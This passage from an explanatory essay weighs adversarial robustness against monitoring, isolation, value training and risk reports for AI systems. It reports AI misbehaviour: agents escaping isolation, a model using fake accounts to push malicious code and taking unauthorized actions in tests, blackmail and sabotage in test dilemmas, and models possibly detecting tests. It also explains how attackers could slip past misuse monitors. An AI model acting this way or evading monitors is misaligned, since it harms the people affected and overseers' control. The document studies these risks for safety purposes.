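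These measures all have drawbacks. Less optimization may make a model less capable, and isolation can fail. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation through a shared server, and a configuration error was enough to connect Claude models to the internet. Judges can also become less useful as models change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

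FAR.AI accepts that some central part of the system must still be trustworthy. In the hospital, this could be the storage that blocks deletions, which is much easier to check than a language model. Fault tolerance therefore still requires worst-case reliability, but it can limit that requirement to a small component that engineers understand.

### Stopping misuse without a robust model

Aidan O'Gara has argued that better adversarial robustness would help prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to make a biological weapon. Greenblatt agreed that it would help, but thought a company could manage the risk without it, as long as people could reach the model only through the company's servers.

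Greenblatt's plan assumes that an amateur would need at least hundreds of answers to make a weapon. The company would remove most biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to users whose identities it had checked. Monitors would scan for suspicious requests, and the company would ban offenders and could report them to the police. Users would learn that they had set off a monitor only when they were banned, so they could not keep adjusting their attack until it worked.

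The monitors in this plan don't have to be very good. Suppose they flag 0.1% of harmless requests, which people then review, and catch only 5% of harmful ones. Someone who needs 100 harmful answers would be caught before the last one with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If 200 people tried, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. Greenblatt would therefore watch the number of open police investigations. If there were more than three, the company would have to close the service or pay for enough human review to make success five times less likely.

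The calculation also assumes that the monitors have an independent 5% chance of catching each request. If an attacker finds a wording that always gets past them, they may miss all 100 requests. In the worst case, the monitors would catch 5% of attackers immediately and never catch the rest. To reveal this weakness, Greenblatt proposes having a red team of biologists and language-model experts, who know roughly how the defences work, try to get about 50 varied requests past the monitors without being banned.

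O'Gara replied that the plan still depends on automated monitors, and estimated the cost of having people read every request instead. If a ChatGPT subscriber sends 300 requests a month and each takes 15 seconds to read, reading them all takes an hour and a quarter. That would cost $6.25 of a $20 subscription at $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour. Monitors that could reliably dismiss 99% of requests would cut the bill by 99%, but O'Gara said that attacks on such systems often succeed at least half the time. Greenblatt answered that those attackers had been free to keep trying, which bans would prevent.

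By the end their views were similar. O'Gara thought that monitors at the time could probably meet Greenblatt's modest standard, but that attacks might improve, especially on models that handle images. Greenblatt expected cybercrime to need far more requests than a biological attack before it did comparable damage, which would leave more time to respond.

The plan has become more plausible because some newer filters take experts hours to beat. But the number of requests is a weaker safeguard when one instruction can start an agent that works for a whole day, and a company can't ban anyone from using a model whose parameters are public.

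### Disputed targets and impossible guarantees

A perfectly robust system will reliably do the wrong thing if its developers have given it the wrong target. Großmann argues that there may be no right target. People want different things, their values change, and AI systems may change those values further. Even when developers choose one definition of alignment, improving a system by that definition can make it worse by another.

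Großmann also describes harm that can occur without any individual system failing. If a program sends police to areas with more recorded crime, they will record more crime there, and the program will send still more police. This loop can escalate even if the records are accurate for the areas police visit. Groups of AI agents can have a similar problem. In one experiment Großmann cites, organizations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics, although all the models had been trained to follow the same principles.

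Some researchers reply that a fair process could choose the principles, even if people never agree on values. Großmann answers that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. Another reply is that preventing catastrophes requires much less agreement. A hospital's staff may argue about which files are worth keeping, but none of them wants the agent to destroy the protected backups. Großmann objects that this works only for catastrophes people can identify in advance.

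Other results concern what anyone can guarantee once the target is fixed. Großmann cites proofs that:

- verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case;
- for systems that can run any program, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm;
- some language models can have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones.

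Like the limit on certifying alignment from observations, these results concern the hardest cases, so a developer can still choose to build a system that is easier to verify. A checker can also reject any system it can't verify, which means rejecting some safe systems but never having to approve a dangerous one. If the hospital's storage blocks all deletions, the hospital doesn't have to predict the effect of every action its agent might take.

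In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that every set of safeguards will let some adversarial prompt through. This can't be true of every filter, since one that blocks all prompts lets nothing through. The statement shown to be unprovable is about the length of the shortest program that could produce a prompt, not about whether a filter would block that prompt. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no way to find such a prompt, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

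The hardness results do count against any plan that depends on one general method for certifying AI systems in open-ended use. The *Guaranteed Safe AI* proposal would instead prove that a system is safe according to a mathematical model of the world. Großmann replies that the proof is only as good as that model. This matters less for the hospital's storage than for an agent that can browse the web.

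### Training values instead of patching failures

Adversarial training corrects failures that somebody has found. If developers could teach a model good values that carried over to new situations, there would be fewer failures to find. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different kinds of text:

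| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of such answers | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the training looked so different from the test. In training, the model only gave advice in a chat, whereas in the test it had to act using software tools. This model also did best overall on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but didn't make the model behave better on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it hides a problem without solving it.

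The explanations in the training data mattered a lot. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the behaviour their developers wanted, then on identical examples of good behaviour. Models first trained on different documents could learn different values from the same examples.

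Patching can sometimes generalize too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. What a model learns from a patch may depend more on the data's quality than on whether the data targets a known failure.

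In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was more cautious. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some training carries over surprisingly far, but developers can't yet count on that happening.

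They are also average-case results, because no adversary in the main comparison searched for the dilemmas the model handled worst. Good values might make that search much harder, or they might leave a few serious failures for an attacker to find.

### What judgements of low risk rest on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its low estimate of misalignment risk on eight claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report makes weaker claims about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is the kind that worst-case methods look for. It claims that the expected harm from this kind is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. But it acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more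 harmful than expected, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

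The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A judgement that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited will stop holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Developers of more capable models will need better evidence about the models' values, safeguards, or both.

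### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by measurement:

| What to measure | Result that favours work on robustness | Result that favours other work |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed to keep a reward model accurate during training | The number rises sharply as models become more capable | The number stays affordable or falls |
| Attacks on models trained to explain good values | Attackers succeed as easily as against other models | Attacks take much more effort, including new kinds |
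| Judges of different kinds facing the same attacks | Most successful attacks fool all of them | At least one judge nearly always raises the alarm |
| A red team making repeated harmful requests | The team gets dozens of answers before a ban | Monitors catch the team after a few requests |
| Time from a failure to its correction | Serious harm happens first | Developers respond before the damage is serious |

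Recent incidents mostly suggest that adversarial attacks are not the immediate problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Nobody had tricked it into doing so. Failures in about a fifth of runs are too common to be a tail risk in that setting, and 43 ordinary runs were enough to reveal them. Better values or tighter limits on internet access would have addressed these failures more directly than a search for rare inputs.

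Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models detected that they were being tested. Researchers could retest the same models with tests that are harder to detect. If the good behaviour persisted, it would support those who want to put more effort into training values. If it disappeared, developers would have models that behave well except in circumstances their tests don't reproduce, which is the failure worst-case methods are meant to find.
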